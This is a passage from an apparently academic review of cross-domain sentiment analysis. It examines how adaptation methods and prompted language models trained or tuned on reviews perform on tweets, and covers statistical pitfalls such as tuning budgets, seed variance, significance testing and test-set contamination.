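*Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls this collection a standard corpus for developing new adaptation algorithms, and Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, developed a neural version of SCL on Amazon reviews. Larger studies often added more products rather than other kinds of text. For example, Sheoran, Kanojia and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendation Chart of Domains for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, compared all pairs of 20 domains, all categories of Amazon reviews. Accuracy across pairs ranged from about 65% to 84%, so moving between products is a real problem, but the study can't show which methods or source domains work best on Twitter.

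Research on robustness has a similar gap. Of the nine sentiment studies surveyed by Yuan and colleagues, only three included tweets in their test sets, while seven included both SST and IMDb, or modified versions of them. They object to that pair in particular because both datasets contain film reviews and are very similar in meaning, which "blurs the line" between testing on familiar data and testing on new data.

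When the test data closely resembles the training data, a method can pass without ever handling the subjects and wording found on Twitter. Such a test can still be hard, since the Amazon-trained T5 scored 17 points lower on SST than on IMDb.

### The same adaptation methods on tweets

Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018), in *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, directly tested whether progress made on the four Amazon categories holds for domains that differ more, which they suspected it might not. They measured how similar the domains' word frequencies were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs of Amazon categories scored between 0.864 and 0.940, while pairs of an Amazon category and a set of SemEval tweets scored between 0.741 and 0.814.

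They compared three adaptation methods with a plain linear classifier that had no adaptation:

- NSCL is Ziser and Reichart's neural version of SCL.
- mSDA corrupts texts by removing features at random, learns to restore them, and uses what it has learned as extra features.
- BLSE is Barnes and colleagues' own method. It starts with separate word vectors for reviews and tweets, and learns to map both into a shared space while learning sentiment from the labelled reviews.

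The researchers trained each method on one Amazon category at a time, then tested it on the other three categories (12 pairs) and on tweets from 2013 and 2016 (eight pairs). They removed neutral tweets so that both domains had two classes. The averages in this table are calculated from their published scores for each pair.

| Method | Mean accuracy, Amazon to Amazon | Gain over no adaptation | Pairs improved | Mean macro-F1, Amazon to tweets | Gain over no adaptation | Pairs improved |
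| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 73.1 | | | 59.0 | | |
| NSCL | 78.1 | +5.1 | 12 of 12 | 59.4 | +0.4 | 4 of 8 |
| mSDA | 76.0 | +2.9 | 12 of 12 | 49.9 | −9.1 | 2 of 8 |
| BLSE | 74.5 | +1.5 | 7 of 12 | 65.4 | +6.4 | 8 of 8 |

(The paper's text credits mSDA with only one improvement on tweets, but its scores show two, both after training on kitchen reviews.)

NSCL performed best on Amazon and improved all 12 pairs, but almost none of its five-point gain carried over to tweets. mSDA also improved every Amazon pair but made results much worse on Twitter. BLSE was the weakest of the three on Amazon but the strongest on tweets, so choosing a method by its Amazon results would have ruled out the best one for tweets.

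On reviews, NSCL gained more when the domains were less alike. Books and DVDs are similar to each other, as are electronics and kitchen appliances. NSCL gained an average of 3.4 points within these two groups and 5.9 between them, where the wording differs more. This trend would have predicted an even larger gain on tweets, but it didn't hold there. The reason may be that NSCL depends on words occurring together, and tweets contain few words. Amazon reviews gave each classifier an average of 76 features, while tweets gave it only 17.

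mSDA looks better on accuracy than on macro-F1. Trained on books, it misclassified only 1.4% of the positive tweets from 2013 but 92.7% of the negative ones, so it was labelling nearly everything positive. About three quarters of those tweets were positive, so these error rates imply an accuracy of about 76%, higher than BLSE's 71%. Labelling every tweet positive would have scored 75%. Barnes and colleagues used macro-F1 on tweets because of this imbalance, and it better reflects how rarely mSDA recognised negative tweets.

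BLSE's advantage calls for some caution because its inventors ran the comparison. This concern doesn't apply to NSCL and mSDA, whose inventors weren't involved in the test on tweets. BLSE also used dense word vectors, learned partly from tweets, while the plain classifier counted words and short phrases. Some of BLSE's 6.4-point gain could therefore come from the better representation of words rather than from adaptation.

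### Pooling the training data

A simpler alternative to adaptation is to train one classifier on every available labelled domain except the target. Mansour and colleagues compared this pooled classifier with SCL on the four Amazon categories. The pooled classifier averaged 80.3% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for SCL and 78.0% for a variant of SCL that uses the labels to choose its pivots. It beat both on books, DVDs and electronics, but not on kitchen appliances.

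The comparison is unequal, as Mansour and colleagues admit. Their pooled classifier learned from three categories, whereas the published SCL results came from adapting one category to another, so the pooled classifier had three times as many labelled reviews. The result is still useful to someone who has all three sets of labels, but it can't show that SCL adds nothing, because SCL might have improved with the extra data too.

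They also tried Hal Daumé's method, which uses some labelled texts from the target. It gives the classifier separate copies of each feature for the source, for the target and for both together, so a word can have a general meaning and one specific to the source or target. They compared it with the pooled classifier on all 27 of their domains, and with an ensemble that trains one classifier per domain and sums their predicted probabilities.

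| Method | Mean accuracy, 26 review domains | Accuracy on tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled classifier | 92.9 | 68.5 |
| Ensemble of classifiers | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| Daumé's method | 83.9 | 61.5 |

Here the methods rank in the same order on tweets as on reviews. The pooled classifier's lead over Daumé's method shrinks from 9.0 to 7.0 points, while its lead over the ensemble grows from 1.8 to 5.0. The test set probably had only 200 tweets, so the difference between the two leads on tweets could be due to chance. Mansour and colleagues had to treat the 26 source domains as one to keep the number of features manageable, which they acknowledge probably weakened Daumé's method. Its large gap from pooling may therefore reflect their version more than the original.

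A fairer comparison followed with a pretrained language model. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and gave every method the same three Amazon categories for training and the fourth for testing. Plain pooled training reached 89.5%. Adversarial training, which teaches the model to hide which domain a text came from, reached 89.3% or 89.6%, depending on where in the network they applied it. The best combinations of separate models for each domain reached 90.0%. (The paper calls these reviews "tweets" in places, but they come from Amazon.)

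Wright and Augenstein found that adversarial training made the model's internal representations of different domains more alike but hardly changed its accuracy. Greater similarity is therefore not enough to improve accuracy. Their results also support Mansour and colleagues' view that pooling is hard to beat, at least among products.

Domain adaptation can hurt even between categories of Amazon reviews. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015), three of the five earlier adaptation methods in the comparison did worse on the four categories than a classifier with no adaptation.

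More recent results don't suggest that newer training methods have solved the problem. Harkare and colleagues' 2026 systems were specially trained on three kinds of review, but they did no better on tweets than plain RoBERTa fine-tuned on hotel reviews alone or Amazon reviews alone.

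## How much of a reported gain can tuning and chance produce?

Some gains reported on Amazon reviews fail to carry over to social-media posts because they weren't real on the reviews either. Researchers who try many versions of a new system and report the best one will usually see a gain, even if the new idea does nothing. The limited size of the test set and the randomness of training can also change the score enough to hide a small improvement or create a false one.

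### The best of many tries

Anyone who trains a classifier has to choose settings, such as how fast it learns and the length of the phrases it looks for. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) found that the number of settings researchers try can determine which system scores higher. It compared logistic regression with a convolutional network on the five-class version of SST, trying 50 random settings for each. The best network scored 40.5% on the development set and the best logistic regression 39.8%. But with fewer than ten tries each, logistic regression had the higher expected score.

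They calculated the expected score for smaller budgets from the same 50 tries. Let P(V ≤ v) be the share of tries that scored v or less. The best of n random tries is at most v only if all n are, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Therefore:

expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

In an invented example, five tries score 36, 37, 38, 39 and 40. The average score is 38, and the formula gives 38.8 for the best of two tries and 39.6 for the best of five. A team that tried five settings for its own system and one for the baseline would, on average, report a gain of about 1.6 points even if the two systems were identical.

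The estimate of 39.6 is slightly too low because the formula can draw the same try twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is biased, and they derived an unbiased one. In the example, averaging over all pairs of different tries raises the estimate for the best of two from 38.8 to 39.0.

Giving both systems the same number of tries may not be fair either. The logistic regression trained in under two seconds and the network in 39, so the same number of tries gave the network far more computing. People also know from experience which settings suit a popular model. Dodge and colleagues therefore mainly ask researchers to report the number of tries, the range of settings and the spread of scores. A win with the larger budget may be due to the budget, but a win with the smaller one would stand even if that system had more tries.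 Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of tries.

Evidence from another field suggests how much a weak baseline can matter. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audits research on SMOTE, a method for tabular data that creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending real ones. In papers that proposed new methods, those methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong classifiers and tuned decision thresholds. The audit also estimates that 37% of applications created the artificial examples before splitting the data, so blends of test examples could end up in the training set.

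### Changing only the random seed

Two training runs with identical settings can still give different scores. Fine-tuning starts with random numbers in the model's last layer and takes the training texts in random order, both controlled by a number called the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 225 times on the two-class version of SST, changing only the seeds. Their best run scored 95.1% on the development set, whereas two earlier papers had reported 92.5% and 93.2% for the same model. STILTs, an extended version of BERT, had also scored 93.2%, so a lucky run of the plain model beat a published improvement on it by almost two points.

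Seeds probably don't explain the whole difference, because the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.28 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 225 should beat the average by about 0.8 points. That would put the average run near 94.3%, already above both published scores. The rest may come from how often the researchers checked the model during training. They found that checking it ten times per pass through the data, rather than only at the end, raised the expected best score.

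With a standard deviation of 0.28 points, the best of five runs should beat an average run by about 0.3 points, and the best of 20 by about 0.5. Some of that advantage is luck with the sentences used to choose the run, and that part disappears if the researchers report the score on a separate test set. Reporting the average and spread over several seeds, for both the baseline and the new system, avoids the problem.

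### Test sets that everyone has used

The same kind of selection can happen across a field. Suppose 20 teams each try a useless idea on the same public test set and check whether the result differs from the baseline at the usual 5% significance level. Half of that 5% covers results worse than the baseline, so each team has a 2.5% chance of a false success. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A team with a false success is the most likely to publish.

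The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, here from 0.05 to 0.0025. But nobody knows how many unpublished attempts people have made on a public test set such as SST's. Keeping the labels secret and limiting submissions slows the damage. (Public test texts can also end up in the training data of large language models, which is a separate problem.)

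Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested whether the ranking of part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on, depends on how the data is split. Researchers had compared taggers for years on the same split of *Wall Street Journal* text into training, development and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick ran six published taggers on that split and on 20 random splits of the same text. Most of the ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, did not. The Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate on the standard split (97.35% against 97.22%), but on only one of the random splits, and it was less accurate than LAPOS on two. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was less accurate on 14 of 20 random splits.

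The drop to one significant result in 20 is partly due to a stricter threshold, because Gorman and Bedrick applied the Bonferroni correction across the random splits. The reversals don't depend on a threshold, though. Gorman and Bedrick recommend testing on several random splits.

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, object that random splits also make systems look too good. They compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples from similar sources in seven language tasks. In predicting the emoji in tweets, their classifier made 12.5% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 9.1% fewer on tweets from a later day. The ranking of systems could change too. Removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on text from another news source.

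Both papers can be right. Random splits can show that a ranking depends on how a corpus was divided, but not that it depends on the corpus itself. To check for dependence on the corpus, Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independently collected test sets. If those are unavailable, they suggest making the training and test texts deliberately different, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones.

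### The standard error of an accuracy

Even a system that nobody has tuned will score slightly differently on another sample of texts. Let p be the probability that it is right about a text drawn at random, and give each text a score of 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p, and the variance of a single score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The average of n independent scores has a variance n times smaller. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

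SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If two systems are tested independently, the variances of their scores add, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). A difference of more than 1.96 times this standard error is significant at the 5% level.

This is enough for a first check of one of the oddest results in BOSS, where EDA, a data-augmentation method, raised T5's accuracy on Amazon reviews but lowered it on tweets. Yuan and colleagues report the accuracies and test-set sizes.

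| Test texts | Number | Plain fine-tuning | With EDA | Change | Standard error of the change | Change in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 38,905 | 90.94 | 91.66 | +0.72 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| SemEval tweets | 20,622 | 49.90 | 48.02 | −1.88 | 0.49 | 3.8 |

Both changes are too large for the choice of test texts to explain. The calculation probably overestimates the effect of that choice, because it treats the two models as if they had been tested on different texts.

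(The number of tweets also suggests that Yuan and colleagues didn't balance the classes in this test set, because it is only ten short of the full SemEval test set from 2016.)

But these standard errors don't include variation between seeds. If the scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of τ points, the standard error of the change becomes √(SE₁² + SE₂² + 2τ²). Yuan and colleagues give only one score per method and don't report τ, so the next table shows results for three values of it. The middle value is the spread that Dodge and colleagues measured for BERT on SST.

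| Assumed standard deviation between runs | Amazon gain, in standard errors | Loss on tweets, in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.28 points | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 points | 0.8 | 1.9 |

If T5 varies between training runs as much as BERT does, the gain on Amazon is no longer significant, but the loss on tweets still is. T5 may vary less than BERT on reviews. It may vary more on tweets, because models from two runs can make similar predictions on reviews and still differ on text unlike their training data. More training runs can settle this. A larger test set reduces only the error that comes from the texts. With five runs of each version and a spread of 0.28 points, the same average gain on Amazon would be about 2.7 standard errors.

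Prompted language models have a similar problem, because they may answer the same question differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In one of his examples, where some questions are much harder than others, a second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, but more answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against making the answers less random just to reduce the variance, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

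### Two systems on the same posts

When two systems classify the same texts, researchers can compare their answers one by one. Here is an invented test on 500 posts:

| | Old system right | Old system wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New system right | 325 | 40 |
| New system wrong | 25 | 110 |

The old system classifies 350 of the 500 posts correctly (70%) and the new one 365 (73%), a gain of 3 points. Both systems are right or both are wrong on 435 posts, so the gain comes entirely from the other 65. Treating the two scores as independent ignores this overlap and gives a standard error of 2.85 points, which makes the gain look like noise.

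McNemar's test uses only the other 65. If the systems were equally good, each of these posts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin, and about 32 or 33 would favour the new system. Instead, 40 do. Write b for the posts that only the new system gets right and c for those that only the old one gets right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46

This corresponds to p ≈ 0.06. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. (An exact binomial test gives about 0.08.) The gain just misses the usual 5% threshold, but that doesn't show that the systems are equally good, because the 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 6.1 points includes both no gain and a large one.

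The paired standard error is 1.6 points rather than 2.85. Miller explains the improvement with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance between two systems' results is positive when they tend to misclassify the same texts, as most do, so a paired comparison is more precise without more test data. The paired test requires each system's answer to every text, so others cannot run it when researchers publish only an accuracy.

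McNemar's test also assumes that the posts are independent. Replies in one thread often share a topic or a running joke, so a system that misclassifies one may misclassify the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Suppose the 500 posts came from 100 threads of five, and the differences in score had a correlation of 0.2 within a thread. The variance of the gain would grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the gain would fall from 1.9 standard errors to 1.4.

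### Small gains on nearly perfect benchmarks

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If the true gain is 3 points and the systems differ on 13% of posts, as in the example, a test on 500 posts will reach significance slightly less than half the time. Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80%.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) calculated the statistical power of several popular benchmarks, including SST-2. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 film-review sentences, and the best system at the time classified 97.2% of them correctly. The paper estimated that a new system would need to gain 1.02 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 0.57 points, roughly what picking the best of 20 random seeds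 could add to BERT's score on the development set.

On a test set of 1,821 sentences, a score of 97.2% leaves about 51 errors. To gain 1.02 points, a system would have to correct 19 of them, more than a third, without making new ones. The standard error also shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, but more slowly than the room for improvement. Halving the errors of a system with 80% accuracy adds 10 points, about 11 times the standard error of its score, while halving them at 97.2% adds 1.4 points, less than four times the standard error.

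Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. Card and colleagues' estimate implies a standard error of about 0.36 points for the difference, so a measured gain has to reach about 0.7 points to be significant. If the true gain were 0.57 points, only about a third of experiments would find it significant, and those would report an average gain of almost 1 point. If researchers published only significant results, the average published gain would be nearly twice the true one.

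Card and colleagues suggest enlarging SST-2 or no longer using it to compare models. That advice is more pressing now that language models score 97–98% on film reviews. It applies less to the two-class Amazon benchmark, whose 400,000 test reviews are enough to detect a gain of 0.15 points, though a gain that small may not be noticeable in use.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share may differ among papers that present new systems and claim an improvement.

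### Why a significant gain may not hold on posts

A significance test doesn't correct for choosing a system by its test-set score. If a team picks the best of 20 versions this way and then runs McNemar's test on it, the p-value doesn't account for the other 19. The team should choose on the development set instead, or correct for all 20 comparisons.

The significance test also applies only to texts drawn in the same way as the test set. Miller's formulas treat the test questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical collection, and the standard error estimates how much the score would vary between samples from that collection. For a random split of Amazon reviews, the collection is more Amazon reviews of the same kind. It is often unclear which collection other benchmarks represent, because Bean and colleagues found that only about 17% of benchmarks used random sampling for any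 of their items.

A tiny p-value on reviews is no evidence that a gain will hold on tweets. If Yuan and colleagues had trained each model many times and confirmed both of EDA's effects, they would have shown that it improves performance on Amazon but reduces it on Twitter.

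## Do large language models remove the gap?

Large language models remove much of the gap. By 2023, GPT-3.5 labelled tweets far more accurately than a model fine-tuned on reviews, and about as accurately as one fine-tuned on tweets. It still scored lower on tweets than on reviews, even though it had not been fine-tuned on either.

### What prompting changes

Fine-tuning T5 on Amazon reviews adjusts its parameters until its answers match the reviewers' star ratings. The model then applies the same boundary between praise and neutrality to tweets. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user describes the task in words and can describe it differently for reviews and tweets. If tweets that only report news are labeled neutral in a benchmark, the user can say so in the prompt instead of paying for new labels.

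In a few-shot prompt, the source domain is the one the examples came from. A zero-shot prompt has no source domain in this sense, but the model's pretraining text may still contain far more reviews than tweets, or the reverse. Many developers also use instruction tuning, which trains the model on labelled tasks written as instructions. Public review datasets are an obvious source of such tasks, so a model tested "zero-shot" may already have trained on labelled reviews.

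Large language models can perform much worse when they are fine-tuned on prompts from one group of users and tested on prompts from another. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested open-weight chatbot models this way. With GPT-4o as the judge, these models lost an average of 88% of their comparisons against the same models fine-tuned on the second group's prompts. The task was general instruction following, not sentiment analysis.

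The wording of the labels also affects the score, and the best wording for one set of posts can be a poor choice for another. Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with seven wordings of the labels on the same 7,122 comments from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Plain "positive", "negative" and "neutral" gave a macro-F1 of 0.73. Naming emotions instead, such as joy or love for positive, raised it to 0.83, while adding a long list of synonyms to each label lowered it to 0.32. On posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the emotion labels lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.62.

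### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Yuan and colleagues tested several prompted models on the BOSS datasets. The table shows accuracy on the three-class task.

| Model | Amazon reviews | SemEval tweets | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews | 90.94 | 49.90 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 85.63 | 68.33 | 17.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Amazon examples | 87.75 | 65.26 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5, tweet examples | not tested | 66.79 | |
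| T0-3B, no examples | 88.33 | 41.08 | 47.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 75.66 | 37.60 | 38.1 |

The gap between Amazon reviews and tweets was 23.7 points smaller for GPT-3.5, given no examples, than for the fine-tuned T5. Better performance on tweets accounted for 18.4 points of the reduction, and worse performance on Amazon reviews accounted for the other 5.3. The fine-tuned model was therefore still the better choice for classifying only Amazon reviews when plenty of labelled ones were available.

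Prompting alone doesn't explain GPT-3.5's success on tweets. T0-3B, a smaller model already trained on a mixture of labelled tasks, had a larger gap between reviews and tweets than the fine-tuned T5. LLaMA-7B did even worse on tweets.

Adding Amazon reviews to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its score on Amazon reviews and lowered its score on tweets, an effect similar to fine-tuning on the source domain but milder. Adding tweets also lowered its tweet score slightly. With text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, Amazon examples raised the tweet score by 2.0 points and tweet examples lowered it by 1.7. These results show little sign that examples from the target domain work better than examples from the source domain.

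Calderon and colleagues tested few-shot models on three of their review domains, with 600 reviews and four examples in each prompt. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 95.2 when the examples came from the same domain as the test review and 94.7 when they came from another. The best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7 on the same reviews. Half a point on 600 reviews is about three reviews, so GPT-4's drop could easily be due to chance.

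GPT-4's worst target drop was 2.0 points, but its worst source drop was 11.0. Because the source drop is the in-domain difference plus the target drop, the in-domain difference for that pair of domains must have been at least 9.0 points. GPT-4 therefore scored much lower on one kind of review than on another, even with examples of the kind being tested. Across the few-shot models, the in-domain difference could account for 94% of the variation in source drop, compared with 34% for the fine-tuned models. These drops are all between kinds of review, not from reviews to tweets.

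The broadest early comparison is by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. They compared prompted models, including GPT-3.5, with a 770-million-parameter T5 fine-tuned separately on each dataset. The tests covered 13 tasks and 26 datasets, with up to 500 test texts per dataset. The table shows accuracy on some of the classification datasets.

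| Test texts | Classes | GPT-3.5, no examples | T5 trained on the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb film reviews | 2 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| SemEval tweets | 3 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 5 | 52.4 | 65.6 |
| SST film-review sentences | 5 | 48.0 | 56.8 |

On tweets, GPT-3.5 matched a T5 model trained on 45,615 labelled tweets. Its 1.7-point lead is smaller than the standard error of its score, about 2.1 points. A better tweet-trained model might have beaten both. GPT-3.5 did clearly worse than T5 only on tasks with five sentiment classes.

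The gap was wider on tasks that require structured answers. For example, a system might have to read "the soup was cold but the waiter was lovely" and identify the soup as negative and the waiter as positive. GPT-3.5 averaged 37.1 on such tasks, compared with 61.1 for T5. Part of this difference came from format, because the scoring required an exact match. When human judges applied the annotation rules to answers on the simplest of these tasks, they accepted 58%, and judges who saw only the prompt accepted 68%.

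Two of the harder tasks involve irony and implied feelings, which can also make social-media posts difficult to classify. GPT-3.5 scored 68.7 on detecting irony in tweets, while T5 scored 79.4. On reviews that imply a feeling without stating it, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 55.0%, below the 56.1% from always choosing the most common label.

Examples didn't help GPT-3.5 on tweets in this study either. Its accuracy fell from 69.4% with no examples to 66.5%, 64.3% and 62.7% with one, five and ten examples per class. T5 improved steadily with more examples but reached only 56.6% with ten per class, so someone with thirty labelled tweets would have done better to prompt GPT-3.5 without using them.

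Zhang and colleagues also tried five more prompts for each task, written by GPT-4. Accuracy on simple classification mostly varied little, but a few prompts did much worse than the rest. The researchers proposed a benchmark, SentiEval, that mixes the tasks and varies the instructions so that a model's score depends less on any single prompt.

### Comparisons since 2025

Recent comparisons still differ on whether fine-tuning is worth the effort. The answer depends on the model, the number of labelled texts and how the dataset handles neutral texts.

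Fine-tuning had a clear advantage on the larger software-engineering datasets that Alfayez and Binkhonain used. On GitHub comments, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.94, while the best zero-shot system scored 0.79 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.77. On Stack Overflow posts, the scores were 0.91, 0.81 and 0.76. The best zero-shot system used a RoBERTa already trained for a related task, classifying sentiment on Twitter. On the smallest dataset, 201 chat messages between developers, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified every test message correctly and four of the five fine-tuned models scored 0.51 or less, but the test set had only about 20 messages.

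These results need some caution, partly because GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from well before the paper's publication in 2026. The researchers also chose label wordings by their scores on the full datasets, including the test texts, which favours the zero-shot systems. With plain labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.73 on all the GitHub comments but 0.46 on the tenth of them used for testing. A random tenth shouldn't differ that much, so something else probably changed between the runs.

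Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, found a similar advantage for fine-tuning on Turkish shopping reviews. Their best model, a fine-tuned Turkish BERT (BERTurk), was 83.7% accurate on 1,274 test reviews. The best prompted model that gave every review a valid label, the open-weight Qwen3 32B, was 77.3% accurate. GPT-OSS 20B was 79.0% accurate on the reviews it labelled but gave no valid label for 148 others. Counting those as errors lowers its accuracy to 69.9%.

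The numbers of correct answers show where Qwen3 lost to BERTurk:

| Reviews | Total | BERTurk right | Qwen3 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive or negative | 986 | 891 | 895 |
| Neutral | 288 | 175 | 90 |

The whole deficit comes from the neutral reviews. BERTurk had learned from labelled examples what these annotators called neutral, whereas Qwen3 had only a prompt. That training also led BERTurk to label some positive and negative reviews "neutral", which accounted for nearly all its errors on those reviews. Karakaş and Şimşek apparently removed stopwords (common words such as "but") from the text they gave every model. This may have hurt the prompted models more, since BERTurk had trained on text stripped in the same way. They tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

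*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (Tohidi, Dashtipour and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompted models on 900 Persian texts from Instagram, divided equally among three classes. GPT-4o was 80.7% accurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.4%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 80.0% and DeepSeek-V3 79.6%. McNemar's test found no significant difference between any two models. The comparison included no fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether training on Persian posts would have helped.

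Newer prompted models have caught up with fine-tuned ones in at least one language. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali sentences that two people labelled independently, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest three-class macro-F1 in October 2026. It scored 0.019 higher than NepBERTa, a fine-tuned model that scored 0.877, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to 0.051. The prompt repeated the annotators' instructions, which made the comparison fairer to the prompted models by explaining what the labels meant. Claude was also given 40 to 60 sentences at a time, while the other prompted models were given one.

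Results for emotions, a related task with more labels, are similar. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared zero-shot systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with models fine-tuned on the datasets the test texts came from. In the main comparison, the zero-shot system scored 0.009 lower on average (90% confidence interval −0.040 to 0.007), and the result for GPT-6 Luna was nearly the same. Differences on individual datasets were large and went in both directions. On Reddit, *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuned models beat every zero-shot setting it tested at classifying how people respond to misinformation. The advantage was largest for comments that expressed belief in the misinformation.

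None of these studies tests a current frontier model on English tweets against a model fine-tuned on them. GPT-3.5's 69% on tweets is from 2023, and models released three years later may score higher.

### Why a gap can remain without training on reviews

In Zhang and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 scored 24.8 points lower on tweets than on IMDb. The gap was 26.2 points for two T5 models, each trained on the dataset it was tested on. Since the gap is almost the same with or without training on the matching domain, most of it probably comes from differences between the two tests.

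The number of classes is an obvious difference. A random guess is right half the time on IMDb but only a third of the time on the tweets. One correction for this is to ask how much of the distance from chance to perfection a model covers:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

GPT-3.5's accuracy is 88% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score on IMDb and 54% of the way on tweets, so the different odds of guessing correctly explain only part of the gap. Having to make finer distinctions in sentiment also matters. On Yelp, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 45 points lower with five classes than with two.

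Neutral texts are a likely cause of many errors, and models differ in how they label them, as annotators do. In Tohidi and colleagues' study, Claude's most common error was labeling neutral texts positive (50 times), while GPT-4o's was labeling negative texts neutral (58 times). The two models had almost the same accuracy but would have produced different estimates of opinion on Instagram. A clearer definition in the prompt may help. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) gives examples of tweets about science that GPT-4o-mini misclassified when the prompt left out the sentiment categories.

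Some cases remain ambiguous even with a definition. Alfayez and Binkhonain traced many zero-shot errors to polar facts, which are factual statements that imply something good or bad. For example, "The app closes when I open a photo" expresses no opinion but is plainly bad news. Annotators may label it neutral if they go by the feeling expressed, or negative if they go by what it implies.

Short posts also leave out information. Tohidi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krugmann and Hartmann, covering more than 3,900 texts from 20 datasets, in which prompted models did better on longer texts and worse on datasets with a neutral class. The rest of the conversation might help a model understand a short reply. But if the annotators saw only the reply, they could label it neutral even when the conversation shows that the writer was furious. A model that used the conversation to recognize the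 anger would then be marked wrong, so a fair test would give the annotators and the model the same context.

Finally, some labels are wrong or disputed. Before choosing their Instagram dataset, Tohidi and colleagues had a native speaker check 150 of its labels, and the speaker accepted 136, or 91%. If the same share holds for the test texts, a model that always agreed with this speaker would score about 91%. The labels could therefore account for nearly half of the difference between 80% and 100%. A single answer also can't show that readers disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) examines this for emotions, comparing four prompted models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

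### Test posts in the training data

A prompted model's training data may have included the test examples. The SemEval tweets and their labels, like the review benchmarks, had been on the web for years when Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5. They warn that such contamination could inflate the scores of large language models on BOSS and make memorization look like an ability to handle new domains.

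Suppose a share c of the test texts is contaminated. The model gets a fraction m of those right and a fraction a of the others, so

measured accuracy = (1 − c) × a + c × m

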